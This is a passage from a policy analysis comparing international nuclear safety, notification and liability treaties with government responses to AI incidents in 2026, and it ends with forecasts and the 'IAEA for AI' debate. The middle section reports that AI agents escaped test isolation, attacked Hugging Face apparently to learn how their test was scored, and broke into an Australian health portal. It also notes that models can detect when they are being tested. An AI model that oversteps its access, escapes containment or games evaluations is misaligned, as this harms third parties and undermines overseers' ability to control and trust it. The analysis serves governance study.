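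Treaties on nuclear liability did exist. The Paris Convention of 1960 covered Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to the rest of the world. The Soviet Union belonged to neither. Julia Schwartz, then head of legal affairs at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, explains that under these treaties the plant's operator must pay for damage whether or not it was at fault, and victims do not have to work out which supplier or contractor caused the accident. In exchange, the operator's liability is capped and expires, usually after ten years. Governments wanted to protect victims without letting the fear of ruinous claims scare off investors.

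Soviet membership in the liability conventions would have changed little. The Vienna Convention required a minimum liability of only about $50 million, less than half of what West Germany paid its own farmers. Even the most generous arrangement of the time, a supplementary fund among Western European countries, paid at most about $430 million. Schwartz puts the total cost of the accident over two decades in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The conventions also send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, so a Bavarian farmer would have had to sue in a Soviet court.

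Governments slowly improved these treaties after Chernobyl. In September 1988, delegates from 51 countries adopted a Joint Protocol that links the two conventions (Boulanenkov and Brands, 1988, *Nuclear Liability*). Victims in a Vienna country can now claim for an accident in a Paris country, and vice versa, if both countries have joined the protocol. By 2006, only 11 of the 18 Eastern European and former Soviet countries in the Vienna Convention had joined it.

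On 12 September 1997 another conference adopted two more treaties (IAEA, 1997). One revised the Vienna Convention to extend the time limit for claims over death and injury to thirty years, though it still provides poor compensation for damage to the environment itself, according to *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006). The longer limit matters because radiation can cause cancer decades after an accident. The other treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, created an additional source of compensation and is open to any state, with or without reactors. It was meant for countries that felt exposed to a neighbour's accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

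That convention did not take effect until April 2015, almost 29 years after Chernobyl. Britain had still not joined when the UK Government presented *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) to Parliament. Western European countries agreed to revise the Paris Convention in 2004, and the changes took effect in January 2022, according to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026), a guide from a nuclear transport industry body. Austria stayed out of all the conventions, and Pelzer notes that its 1998 liability law contradicts their principles. This is understandable, since Austria has no reactors to protect and there are several in neighbouring countries.

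Under the reforms, victims of a future accident would probably receive more money. But the reforms give a worried neighbour almost no influence over how a reactor operates before an accident, because the operator's liability is capped and insurers pay much of it. Higher caps could raise premiums for badly run plants, but only if insurers could tell which plants those were.

The weakness of neighbouring countries explains the outcome after Chernobyl better than the outcome after Fukushima, because Fukushima did little damage outside Japan. In 2011 the pressure for compulsory review came from Amano and from governments worried about reactors in general, with hardly any foreign claimants to support them.

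### What was ready before the accident

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis can open a short "policy window", and that the proposals adopted during it are usually ones already worked out. The nuclear record fits this quite well. The two 1986 treaties took four weeks to draft because the IAEA already had guidelines on both subjects. Its members had been discussing emergency assistance since 1958, and the Agency had written four model agreements that it never published. The idea for the Joint Protocol on liability dates from 1974 and was revived in 1984, two years before Chernobyl gave governments a reason to finish it.

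Binding safety standards had no such history. Pelzer knew of no serious effort by a group of states before 1986 to make the technical standards mandatory. More than 170 experts from 48 countries met in November 1986 with the IAEA's published standards but no draft treaty. GAO reports that they concluded mandatory international rules were not necessary, but also that they proposed turning some standards into minimum rules "or guidelines". Switzerland did not propose its amendment until 33 months after Fukushima.

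A similar pattern appears in nuclear security, which deals with theft and sabotage. On 6 September 2001, five days before the attacks on New York and Washington, the IAEA's director general appointed a group to draft an amendment to the physical protection treaty. The parties adopted the amendment in 2005. It includes a binding duty to protect nuclear material and plants inside their own borders.

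Having a draft ready was not enough. The staff's draft of the 1986 Assistance Convention would have required a state to use its "best endeavours" to help when asked. Blix admitted that this obligation "does not go very far", and the negotiators removed it anyway. Proposals may also be ready because they require little and nobody has fought them. A complete draft treaty on compulsory inspections, had one existed in April 1986, would have saved months, but the United States, France and Britain would still have had to consent to it.

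Nor did slower work lead to stronger rules, since the CNS took eight years and still stopped at reporting.

### Upgrades without a binding rule

The failure to make review compulsory matters less if countries made their plants safer anyway. France and the United States are the most useful comparison, because France wanted stronger international rules in 2011 and 2015 and the United States resisted them both times. French operators planned to spend about seven times as much per reactor as American operators.

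In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of all power and to install better water-level instruments in the pools that hold used fuel. It also ordered stronger vents for reactors similar to those at Fukushima. In 2015 it decided not to require filters on those vents, although filters would hold back most of the caesium if operators had to release steam. French reactors had had filtered vents since the 1990s. American plants therefore gained more protection against the start of a meltdown than against the long-term contamination that the Swiss amendment was about.

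Binding rules don't explain why France did more than the United States, because neither country was under one. French operators began their programme before the EU strengthened its directive in 2014. French regulators had long expected owners to keep improving old plants, which explains both the spending and the government's support for a treaty that would require the same of other countries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that signing a stricter treaty would have made the United States do more, and the United States would not have signed one.

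Japan's new regulator brought in much stricter rules in 2013 and applied them to existing plants. Operators gave up eleven reactors outside Fukushima prefecture, partly because the upgrades would have cost too much, so American worries about closures were realistic. Japan also shows that a government can impose the strictest kind of backfitting under its own law if it has had an accident on its own territory.

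Improvements were delayed in several EU countries despite binding rules. The EU's duty had a clearer effect on reviews, since even members without reactors hosted IRRS missions, while the number of OSART missions worldwide barely rose under the voluntary plan. A compulsory rule would probably have affected which countries received reviewers more than what operators built. It might have most helped countries with old reactors, weak regulators and no prospect of EU membership.

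Counting accidents cannot settle the question, because accidents on the scale of Fukushima are rare. There has been none since 2011. But if they happened at random about once every 25 years, the gap between Chernobyl and Fukushima, there would be a better than even chance of seeing none in 15 years, even without better rules. Hibbs thinks the CNS may well have raised safety standards but says its success "can't really be quantified".

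### Whether strict duties would have driven states out

Defenders of the weaker agreements say that the countries that most needed a strict treaty would not have joined it, as several governments told GAO in 1993.

This argument is strong for 1994, and its defenders usually understated it. The three governments that told GAO they wanted binding standards had no working nuclear power plants, so a treaty that only they joined would have covered no reactors. The 18 countries in GAO's sample that did run reactors had 87% of the world's total, and all of them preferred general principles. A strict text would have kept out Russia and Ukraine, along with most of the countries that were supposed to put pressure on them. By 2015, every country with a nuclear power plant except Iran had joined the looser treaty, according to Hibbs.

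The argument is weaker for the Eastern European countries, because some of them later closed reactors to join the EU, which was a far harder condition than admitting an inspection team.

The argument that compulsory review would drive countries away had little force in 2015, because the Swiss amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. Civil aviation is also a counterexample. ICAO kept its members when it made audits compulsory, though a government that left would have put its airlines at risk.

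Governments could have avoided the danger with an optional protocol, a separate agreement that willing members of a treaty can join while the others carry on as before. In 2000 the chairman of INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, suggested a protocol to the CNS, or something similar, for research reactors, which the treaty does not cover. Many of these reactors were old, shut down without a plan for dismantling, or outside the control of an independent regulator. No country would have had to leave the CNS over the protocol. In 2004 the IAEA's members instead adopted a voluntary code of conduct, which had no procedure for a government to declare that it would follow the code.

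## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the first official responses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into computer systems without permission, including an Australian government website. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own, for example by searching the web and running programs.) Nobody died, fell ill or had to leave home, so the harm was far less than that of a reactor accident. But the incidents crossed a border and embarrassed a government, which makes them an early, small-scale test of how governments respond.

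### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Other OpenAI models also broke into outside companies' online resources, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

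Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation, just as an IAEA mission depends on the host country's cooperation.

### The Australian health portal

The second case involved Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the dates from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament:

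- **18 June** (early on 19 June in Canberra). An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
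- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.
- **11 September.** Staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.
- **19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.
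- **6 October.** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing, which White covered in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and Reuters. The agent also reached three other government systems.

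The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened, by Australian dates. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email, and Australian officials took nine more to tell the prime minister's office. A strict duty to report would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A round-the-clock contact point, which the 1986 nuclear convention requires of every party, would have shortened the last nine days.

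Services Australia appears not to have noticed the agent. Radiation monitors detected the ruthenium cloud of 2017, but no comparable system warns a country that a foreign AI agent has been inside its computers. The affected government may therefore depend on the developer for notification even more than a reactor's neighbours depend on its operator.

### Reporting duties that already existed

Legislators had already written laws on reporting AI incidents. Unlike the nuclear agreements, these laws require companies to report to a government.

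The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes furthest. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. On the four-level scale, companies in the EU market have a binding duty to notify (level 1) and to admit reviewers (level 3). They must also assess and reduce serious risks, but this general duty falls short of a set standard (level 4).

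The Act probably would not have required OpenAI to report the portal incident, even if the portal had been European. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and an agent that read some files probably caused none of these. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and the portal agent was a prototype in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply to an agent operating on the internet.

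California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve injury, death or a catastrophe, so the portal case probably fell outside the Act as well. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks, which is close to the second level of obligation, reporting on one's own safety, but they do not have to admit an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

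Australia had no such law. OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, told its parliament that disclosing such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

The EU and California laws also do not require the officials who receive a company's report to warn the country where the damage occurred. The company has met its duty once it reports to Brussels or Sacramento. For reactor accidents, the 1986 convention requires the state to give that warning.

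### Australia's plan

In September the government commissioned a "rapid review" by its own departments and security agencies. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents.

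Albanese went further the same day and announced that a law would make reporting compulsory, with a new regulator to enforce it. Companies that develop the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia would have six duties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm:

1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
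2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
5. Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to updated standards and rules.

This covers the first three levels of obligation, and the sixth duty could lead to the fourth if the standards become specific. Because the plan includes development, it would also cover unreleased models, such as the one that entered the portal. But the government has published no draft law, and Piper Alderman notes that nobody has yet defined a "notifiable" incident or said what "rapidly" means. The Early Notification Convention left the same two questions open, and governments argued about them in 1986 and again in 2017.

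The plan uses market access as leverage, much as the US aviation authority does with foreign airlines. OpenAI is helping to build a very large data centre outside Sydney, so it has something to lose. The leverage fails with a developer that wants no Australian business, because its agents could still reach Australian websites.

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had asked for more on 12 October, advising Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and to give security agencies early access to any model trained in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report made 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry*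 (2026). Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies in several countries that test models. Of the Australian proposals, this comes closest to international review, since Australia would accept a foreign institute's evaluation.

The committee and the rapid review differ on punishment. The committee wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on its mandatory reports, though they could still investigate independently. The review also suggested exploring such protection, including for near misses, but it raised the possibility of a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, favours criminal liability because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

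A company that might be prosecuted for an incident has a reason not to search thoroughly for one, and OpenAI found the portal case only because it searched its old records. The committee's approach therefore seems better for early warning, though it lets some careless companies escape punishment. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal.

### Washington, Beijing and the companies

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI risks and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published nearly the same wording the next day. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts also name the subject differently, because the Trump administration prefers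 "super intelligence" to "AI".

The channel belongs at the first level, but it does not yet come with a duty to notify. Neither announcement defined an incident, set a deadline or required either side to use the channel. It also covers only two countries, so it would not have helped Australia.

The channel was still unfinished on 11 November. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments "are establishing" it so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a small step towards the second level, though officials can exchange methods without saying anything about how safe their own country's models are.

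It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But no written statement included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten understanding is hard to place on the scale, and this one concerns how armies use AI, not what governments tell each other after an accident.

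On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside experts work inside it as embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. In content, this is the third level, and it is probably more thorough than an OSART visit because the evaluators stay, though the company can still ask them to leave.

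On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord also goes part of the way to the third level, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Proposals for international rules

Britain has made the most ambitious proposals for international rules. But on 18 November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which found ten gaps in Britain's own rules. Britain had no mandatory incident reporting, no legal right to examine models and no power to halt a release. Its AI Security Institute tests models only when developers cooperate, and the committee said this does not guarantee that the institute will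 see models before release or that developers will disclose incidents.

Domestic law could fill those gaps in principle, but the committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the country chairs the G20 group of large economies.

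On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted international agreement on four points. The two that match levels on the scale are that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents swiftly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The other two concern human control of AI and its benefits to the public.

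Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He has not said whether it would be a treaty. Like the Vienna Declaration, it could set demanding principles without legal force.

VOA reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. This was a general objection, not a response to a particular proposal or a refusal of international review. No government seems to have asked for an international investigation of either break-in. Australian agencies examined the portal case, and METR and OpenAI itself were among those that examined the attack on Hugging Face.

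### What the incidents prompted

| Response | Who owes what to whom | Level | Status in early December 2026 | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers to the Commission | 1 and 3 | Binding | None; older law |
| California and New York laws | Developers to the state | 1 and 2 | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | None; older laws |
| Evaluator pledges | Developers to outside experts | 3 | Voluntary | Probable, for Hugging Face |
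| US–China channel | Each government to the other | 1, without a clear duty | Agreed in September; unfinished in November | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Developers to auditors | 3, in part | Voluntary | Unclear |
| Australian plan | Developers to the government | 1 to 3 | Bill due in 2027 | Strong |
| Manchester Compact | Developers to governments and experts | 1 and 3 | Proposal for 2027 | Partial |

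All the binding duties predate the break-ins. Everything that followed was still voluntary, unfinished or only proposed in early December, though that is a short time to pass a law. Even the Early Notification Convention took five months after Chernobyl.

Australia offers the best evidence that an incident changed policy, because the rapid review's recommendation on agents describes almost exactly what had happened. But parliament had set up its AI committee in August, before OpenAI told anyone in Canberra about the portal. According to Information Age, the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which suggests that the breach sped up and sharpened a plan the government already had.

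The portal incident cannot have prompted the evaluator pledges, since Amodei made his on 12 September, while OpenAI's email was still with technical staff at Services Australia. The attack on Hugging Face, which had been public for two months, is a much more likely influence. The US–China channel is harder to explain, because it followed weeks of calls for regulation by prominent people in technology and politics but also grew out of a series of summits that dealt mostly with trade.

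In Britain, the Commons committee cited agents that had escaped their test environments and entered government systems. Burnham had a more recent reason, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computers days before he spoke to MPs, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools. That case differs from the other two because people seem to have directed the attack, and a duty on developers to report their own agents' behaviour might not have revealed it.

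## What the nuclear record predicts after a serious AI accident

The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how governments would act after a deadly AI accident. Chernobyl and Fukushima are closer comparisons, though AI models differ from reactors in ways that change some of the predictions.

In the predictions below, a serious AI accident is one in which an AI system does something neither its developer nor its user intended, and so kills at least ten people or causes at least $1 billion of damage, with some of the harm outside the developer's country. The thresholds are arbitrary, but without them people could argue afterwards about whether an accident counted. The definition leaves out deliberate attacks, which governments treat as crimes or acts of war.

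### Predictions that events could refute

Each deadline runs from the date of the accident. The confidence figures are judgements that already account for the differences between reactors and AI.

| Subject | Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within a year, at least ten governments, including the United States and China, promise to tell each other about serious AI accidents | A year without such a promise | 55% |
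| Military systems | If that promise comes, it leaves states free not to report accidents with military AI | A duty to report them | 90% |
| Foreign reviewers | For five years, no treaty that includes the United States and China makes its members admit foreign or international reviewers | Such a treaty takes effect | 85% |
| National law | Within two years, a country or the EU passes a new law that makes developers admit outside reviewers | No new law, or a worldwide treaty first | 80% |
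| Models already in use | In international talks, the longest dispute is over applying new rules to existing models | Another issue holds up the talks for longer | 35% |
| Host states | If the United States or China opposes compulsory review, other governments do not bring a treaty on it into force within five years | They do | 75% |

Only Chernobyl shows how fast governments can agree to notify each other of an accident, because the notification treaty already existed when the Fukushima plant failed. Governments needed five months in 1986, but the IAEA hosted the talks and already had guidelines to work from. AI has no such agency, so the prediction allows a year. The incident channel that the United States and China are setting up makes agreement more likely, because both governments have accepted the principle. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article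 for an American think tank, point out that Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. The chance of a legally binding notification treaty within a year is probably about 25%.

The United States and China would use a direct channel on AI to warn each other about serious incidents with their own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account of a speech by Bessent from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Like the 1986 convention, the channel would rely on governments to report accidents that they may not know about or may not admit.

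The US government might well not know about a serious AI accident. No federal law makes American AI developers report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian analysis. Bills that would require reporting have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord sets no duty to notify regulators. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports, but it is not a regulator. Nuclear licence holders, by contrast, must report accidents to their regulator. Without a similar duty on AI developers, a notification agreement would be easy to sign because it would require little, but it would not be much use after an accident.

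Progress before an accident is easier to measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on preparations such as signing a risk-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI and joining a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. These tests are looser than the one in the table, since a memorandum with a single friendly country would pass the first.

The prediction that governments will refuse compulsory visits by foreign reviewers has the longest record behind it, since for forty years they have refused a worldwide duty to admit safety reviewers to nuclear power plants. The best evidence against it comes from chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can visit any of its 193 member states, including the United States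 and China. Governments accepted these inspections to catch cheating over weapons, as they did with nuclear safeguards. A treaty on AI weapons might therefore bring compulsory inspections sooner than a treaty on AI accidents, and such inspections would count against the prediction.

The prediction about national law is already partly true, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a model. It should therefore be judged by whether an accident leads to a new legal duty. Japan imposed strict rules on its plants two years after Fukushima, while the EU took more than three years to strengthen its nuclear safety directive. Australia has announced a law on AI review, which makes it more likely that at least one country will act in time.

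Two accidents alone cannot support high confidence. If governments refused compulsory review after only half of all major accidents, there would still be a one-in-four chance that they refused it after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate whether a run will continue, gives 75% after two cases out of two. Even that is generous, because the same agency and many of the same governments took part both times, so the cases are not independent. Estimates higher than 75% also depend on the causal argument that a treaty binds only governments that consent to it, and the states with the most to regulate have had reasons to refuse. Readers who doubt this argument would be justified in using lower estimates.

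### Where the comparison fails

A reactor can run for forty years or more, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. Backfitting an old reactor can cost more than its owner will pay, but an AI developer can usually build a new requirement into its next model. This makes a dispute over existing systems less likely and a binding standard a little easier to accept. Developers have until August 2027 to make general-purpose models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, and they will have retired most of those models by then.

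Customers keep other AI systems, such as those built into medical devices or used to sort job applications, for much longer. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules applied, until their makers significantly change the design. Governments treated old reactors similarly, and an accident with an exempt AI system could start the same argument over the exemption.

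Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to upgrade, because the developer cannot update or recall the copies and often does not know who has them. If one of these models caused the accident, the dispute over existing systems could be worse than the one over the Swiss amendment, because a regulator can at least order the owner of an old reactor to act.

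AI models are replaced quickly, which also makes treaties less suitable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on the computing power used to train any one model. It acknowledges that better algorithms would soon make a fixed cap outdated, and recommends letting regulators revise it quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. A treaty amendment can take a decade to be ratified by enough parliaments, which pushes binding rules towards national and regional law.

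AI services cross borders as aircraft do, so a government can refuse to let a foreign company sell them. Austria had no similar power over Soviet reactors. Control over market access makes national law more likely and gives host states less control over the rules, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules even if the US government objects. But a ban would deprive the country's own businesses of useful tools, and it would not keep out an agent that breaks into a website from abroad. The leverage is greatest for large markets such as the EU and much smaller for a country the size of Norway.

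Technical standards for AI are less settled than reactor standards were in 1986. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, explains that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and cites research in which models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. European standards bodies have repeatedly delayed the standards meant to support the AI Act. These problems make a binding standard for model behaviour less likely, and they give a government that dislikes outside review a reasonable argument that reviewers would learn little.

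Containment is an exception because it is ordinary engineering. In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted developers to keep these models off external networks at first. An inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model would misuse the connection. If governments adopt a binding technical standard after an accident, it will probably cover containment.

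The leading AI developers are few and private, and they compete with each other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international rules to concern only the five to ten largest companies. A team could visit ten developers every year with little more effort than the IAEA already spends on plant reviews, so cost is an even weaker reason for refusing reviews than it was for reactors. But competition makes industry peer review less likely for AI. Nuclear operators could open their plants to each other through WANO because they rarely competed for customers, whereas an AI company would be showing its methods to firms trying to overtake it. Reviewers will therefore have to come from governments or independent bodies.

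Governments are not well prepared to test AI models. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, Delo reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Yet the main US testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, about $250,000 for each American model, while the British institute has nearly $90 million. In China, some agencies with authority over AI companies lack the skills to test models, and many people with those skills work at private institutes that cannot demand access.

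AI also has greater military value than a civil power reactor. A government could open a power station to foreign engineers and keep its weapons sites closed, but the same AI model may write software for a bank and plan operations for an army. This makes a military exemption more likely and compulsory foreign review less likely. Such an exemption could cover many of the models that worry other governments most. Notification is also harder, because reporting an accident may reveal what a model can do. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method of verifying compliance with the treaty on biological weapons because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information.

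The lack of an AI agency may matter less than it seems. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff, argues that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. These are good reasons not to put the notification figure below 55%. But both bodies began as groups of rich countries, and an AI agency without China would leave out some of the leading developers.

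### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA spread in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders and several academics proposed one. Belfield lists the UN secretary-general and the Pope among the supporters. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed mandatory testing before release, independent audits and joint reporting of serious incidents. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that they also want UN members to work towards an institution that would set standards and help with verification, and that Støre compared it to the IAEA. More than 20 other countries supported the proposal.

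Other advocates compare AI with nuclear weapons. In the same month, Robinson and Üzümcü cited the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as evidence that governments can manage global risks (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). A candidate for UN secretary-general also wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons, according to a Digital Journal headline (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

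Most academic writers who recommend the IAEA as a model for AI mean its safeguards, not its safety reviews. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed ten that discuss the IAEA as a model. Her survey of international institutions covers safeguards, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control, but not the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The works that discuss power plant safety mostly cover national regulators such as the American NRC. Writers on AI governance have therefore largely overlooked the attempts to make international safety review compulsory, although these are the closest precedent for what many advocates now want.

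Some writers credit the IAEA with safety powers that it does not have. Belfield writes that the Agency monitors "the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants" to ensure that companies and governments comply with agreed safeguards. In fact, the Agency's safeguards inspectors check nuclear material, and its safety reviewers come only by invitation. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, attributes "rigorous inspections" to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety but cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty for them. Rost correctly notes that national regulators keep control of safety and plant operation.

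It is easy to confuse nuclear safeguards with nuclear safety because the IAEA handles both, and because AI developers use "safeguards" for the protections they build into a model. This confusion makes compulsory safety review look like something governments have already accepted. A diplomat who asked for an AI agency with the IAEA's existing powers over safety would get published standards, reviews by invitation and administrative support for a few treaties.

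Critics of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly argue that inspection would not work. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Hatz's list of objections includes the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies and the lack of international agreement about the risks. Several of the scholars she cites expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions rather than a single agency.

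Belfield answers the main objections. Major governments already agree that the most advanced AI could threaten national security, and testing will give them better evidence. A trained model is intangible, but training one takes huge data centres and scarce chips that inspectors can count. Most assessments find that the IAEA has done well at developing safeguards and detecting breaches.

Data centres are a good answer to critics who think AI leaves nothing physical to inspect, but inspecting them does not help much with safety. Counting chips can show that a company has trained a large model, but not whether it tested the model carefully. Nuclear safeguards likewise don't show whether a plant is run safely. We also can't infer from the IAEA's successes with safeguards how governments would react to compulsory safety review.

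Both sides also give too much weight to whether inspection is technically possible. Reactors are large, cannot move and are easy to find, and OSART teams had shown by 1986 that foreign experts could review them usefully. Governments still refused to make the visits compulsory. Better ways to verify what AI companies are doing would remove one excuse for refusing, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think governments would then accept compulsory inspections.

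In reply to critics of the whole comparison between AI and nuclear technology, Hatz argues that it can be useful even where the two differ, because it also shows what is unlikely to work and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The record of refused safety review is useful mainly as a warning about what is unlikely to work.

### What advocates of binding review could do differently

Nobody had a draft of Austria's binding standards when Chernobyl exploded. Advocates of AI review could prepare a short treaty now, before an accident, and settle its hardest definitions. The most useful one to settle is the trigger for notification, which the 1986 convention left vague. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) deals with such triggers and thresholds and cites the 1986 convention. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*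 (2025), the EU's voluntary code already gives AI developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

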